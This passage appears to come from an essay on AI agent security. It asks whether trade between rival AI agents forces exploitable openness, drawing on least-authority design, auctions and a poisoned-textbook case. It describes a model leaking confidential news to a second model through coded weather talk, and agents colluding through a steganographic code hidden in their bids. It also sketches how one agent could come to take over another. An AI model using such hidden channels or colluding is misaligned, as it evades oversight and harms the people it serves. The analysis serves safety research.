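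*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work, and its argument has a similar gap. Hasan proves that a fixed proof system can't establish both that a case complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds a given bound, once that bound is above some threshold. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex case that complies. But the system may be able to prove compliance and fail only to prove the complexity. For example, if the policy allows everything, certifying compliance is trivial.

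Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case. That is a good idea, but it wouldn't help with the cases his conclusion describes, because if the system has no proof that a case complies, the sender has none to attach.

NIST's practical advice is better than the theorem behind it. Vassilev recommends that developers constantly search for new attacks, update their defenses, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The evidence for this advice comes from experiments, such as one in which adapted attacks defeated most of 12 published defenses. These results are for particular models and could change as models improve.

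### Rivals who keep looking

In the public hijacking contest, attackers kept succeeding for as long as they kept trying, which supports the fourth premise. But finding a bad response is worth only as much as the response costs the victim. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula. If α is the share of hostile users, σ is the chance that a hostile user succeeds, and λ is the smallest loss from a success, then:

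expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one carrier in twenty is hostile, a hostile carrier succeeds 20% of the time, and a success costs the buyer 50,000 euros. On an average trade, the buyer can then expect to lose 500 euros to hostile carriers and gain only 237.50 euros from honest ones.

Now suppose the buyer's permissions cap the loss at 1,500 euros. Even if every hostile carrier succeeds, the expected loss is 75 euros. The trade is worth making as long as fewer than one carrier in seven is hostile. The buyer can calculate this without knowing how clever the carriers are.

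The number of hostile carriers can grow, because profitable cheating attracts more cheats and a software agent can return under a new name. The buyer could require a deposit of 5,000 euros from each carrier. If a carrier gains 1,500 euros by cheating and loses its deposit when caught, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 30%. But the carrier then has to trust whoever holds the deposit, since a dishonest buyer could falsely accuse it of fraud.

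*Gaming the Future* recommends penalties of this kind for repeated dealings in which misbehavior leaves evidence. The penalties work badly against an unnoticed leak, or against a single theft worth more than any deposit the thief could lose. An able rival may well find the bad responses, but the premise doesn't show that the losses must be large.

### The case for no

*Gaming the Future* starts from a difference between physical and digital walls. Enough force can break any physical wall, but if a program has no reference to a bank account and the computer works correctly, no amount of effort will let the program reach the account. Computers can create such boundaries using very few resources. The book cites seL4 as the best evidence that such boundaries can hold, because it has a proof and has survived attacks by professionals.

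Total separation would prevent cooperation as well as attacks, so agents that need to work together should keep the openings between them small. Under least authority, each request carries only the access it needs, just as a customer gives a delivery company the package but not the house keys. This limits the damage from an attack even when no one recognizes it.

The last step is to repeat this at every level, from companies and computers down to programs and the objects inside them. The book describes a table with a row for each agent and a column for each valuable resource. A square is red if the agent could damage the resource. Least authority removes red squares from the rows, and testing and proof remove them from the columns. If each level removed one-ninth of the remaining red squares, about 9% would be left after twenty levels. The book offers these numbers only as an illustration.

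This is a good answer to the claim that a cleverer rival must always win. In DARPA's helicopter test, the attackers had full control of the camera's partition and still couldn't break out of it. But Miller, Peterson and Duettmann make concessions that narrow their conclusion considerably.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann concede in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that seL4's security rests on assumptions that aren't strictly true, such as an accurate model of the hardware, and that perfect security may be unattainable. They add that a manufacturer could build a secret way into the hardware, which a proof about software wouldn't reveal. This is a serious problem for two agents who don't trust each other if one of them makes the other's chips.

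They also accept that cooperation needs holes in the boundaries, and that every hole carries some risk. For example, the delivery company can still lose the package. The book therefore argues for greatly reducing exposure rather than eliminating it.

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the layers fail independently. If three layers each fail 1% of the time, an attack gets through all three one time in a million. But if they run on the same chip, and there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw that defeats them all, the risk is about a thousand times higher. The difficulty may also not multiply if an attacker can work on one layer at a time. In the Pixel 9 attack, each flaw took weeks of separate work, so the second layer added to the total work but didn't multiply it.

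Finally, owners have reasons to make their agents more open. Peterson and colleagues observe that a young company often gains more from improving its product than from security, because attackers prefer larger targets. Once it is large, it has the resources to manage its weaknesses without fixing them. An agent's owner has a similar incentive, because protections like those in FIDES can make an agent fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. An owner who sees failed tasks every day and has never seen a theft will be tempted to relax the rules. This makes exploitable openness likely but not unavoidable.

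### Rivals who exchange only sealed bids

Imagine that two rival carriers each use an agent that is far better than any person at finding flaws. Once a day, at a fixed time, each agent sends an auction program its bid for a load, as a whole number from 0 to 2,047. The program announces the winner and the price. The agents have no other contact.

Both agents can gain from this arrangement, because each wins the loads it can carry more cheaply. The auction program can be fully verified, and anyone can list all 2,048 messages it accepts from each agent. Neither agent can send the other an instruction. If the program pays the winner the losing bid, an agent that knows its costs and never bids below them can't lose money on a load, whatever its rival does.

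Bids can still influence an agent that forecasts prices from past auctions. A rival could bid high for a month to make the agent expect high prices, and then undercut it. The bids are as simple as before, but the agent now responds to them in a more complicated way. It would lose some business but not its savings, because the rule against bidding below cost still holds.

The agents could also collude. If each used the last digit of its bid as a code, it could send the other about 1,200 bits a year, or roughly 150 characters. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, describes a similar code in an experiment by De Witt and colleagues. They gave a model bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, the model mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second model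 worked out what it meant. Such a code requires a willing receiver, so in the auction it mainly threatens the customers.

The auction refutes the claim that *all* useful interaction forces exploitable openness, but it doesn't show how much useful interaction can take this form.

### A rival's textbook

Suppose one agent has spent years developing a new science of materials and sells a textbook on it to a rival. The rival can't repeat the experiments, so it can't check much of the book. To benefit, it has to let the book change how it designs thousands of products, including some that nobody has imagined yet.

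The author could include one false passage that makes one design in a million fail. A reader that tested 10,000 designs at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding the problem. The author knows which design is affected and can wait until the reader builds it.

The reader has some defenses. It could give the book to a confined copy of itself and accept only designs that come with a proof or are easy to test. It could buy a second textbook from an independent author and look for disagreements. It could use the new materials in small bridges before large ones. Each defense gives up part of the book's value, and none works for advice on which research to pursue for the next ten years.

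Even a worthless textbook would leave Blackwell's ideal reader no worse off, because that reader would already know how often such an author lies, and about what, and would discount each passage accordingly. An agent with limited time and knowledge can't discount passages this way.

The argument that useful interaction forces exploitable openness is strongest here. The book is valuable because it changes the reader's judgment in situations that nobody can list, and the author knows more about those situations than the reader. The reader can limit its losses by limiting what it does on the book's advice, but a low limit also keeps it from getting the full benefit.

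### Trading and staying separate

If useful interaction generally does force exploitable openness, two agents with different goals can stay separate only by giving up the larger gains from trade. If they trade freely, the one better at finding flaws may gradually gain control of the other. An agent that expects this might refuse contact, attack first, or negotiate a merger while it still has something to offer.

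If useful interaction does not force exploitable openness, many agents can trade for a long time without any of them taking over the others through their messages. Foresight Institute relies on this because it wants many AIs that hold each other in check rather than a single dominant AI, however good its values. Each AI would be small compared with the rest combined and would have an interest in upholding the shared rules. Peterson and colleagues recognize that such rules are only as strong as the security of the computers that enforce them.

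The auction and the textbook suggest that the answer depends on what the agents trade. Goods, computing time and proved theorems can pass through narrow interfaces, but teaching, advice and joint planning often can't. Two agents could agree to trade only what fits through a narrow interface, but an agent that also accepts textbooks might grow faster. If it grew by 5% a year and a more cautious agent by 2%, it would be more than four times as large after fifty years, assuming they started at the same size and nobody exploited the faster-growing agent's openness. The cautious agent might then be secure against every message but still vulnerable to a much larger neighbor.

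### Bad bargains

Even a perfect interface doesn't protect a weaker party from a bad bargain. Suppose only one carrier serves the buyer's town, and it correctly guesses that the buyer would pay up to 1,500 euros. It offers to move the crates for 1,499 and refuses to negotiate. The message is valid, the quote is honest, and the truck arrives on time. The buyer gains 1 euro and the carrier gains 499, and the gap between them grows with each such trade.

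*Gaming the Future* puts great weight on voluntary cooperation, because people agree to a trade only if they expect it to make them better off. But a buyer who agrees to the carrier's terms expects only to be better off than if the crates stayed where they are. The carrier can make that alternative worse without breaking into anything, for example by buying every other carrier that could serve the town.

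Security does protect the buyer's ability to refuse. A carrier that could take over the buyer's agent wouldn't need to leave the buyer even 1 euro. But the buyer needs competition to get a good price. In the auction with three carriers, the same buyer paid 1,100 euros.

Foresight Institute accepts that computer security alone misses some harms, such as those that arise when an agent profits from misbehaving. It recommends combining limited permissions with methods such as rewards for cooperation, careful selection of agents, and monitoring. These methods help a buyer get what it paid for, but they don't give it more to bargain with.

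Peterson and colleagues consider this problem in a future where AI surpasses people at everything and human skills have little or no economic value. Even with secure computers, people could then make only poor bargains. Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that they would own something valuable before the bargaining began.
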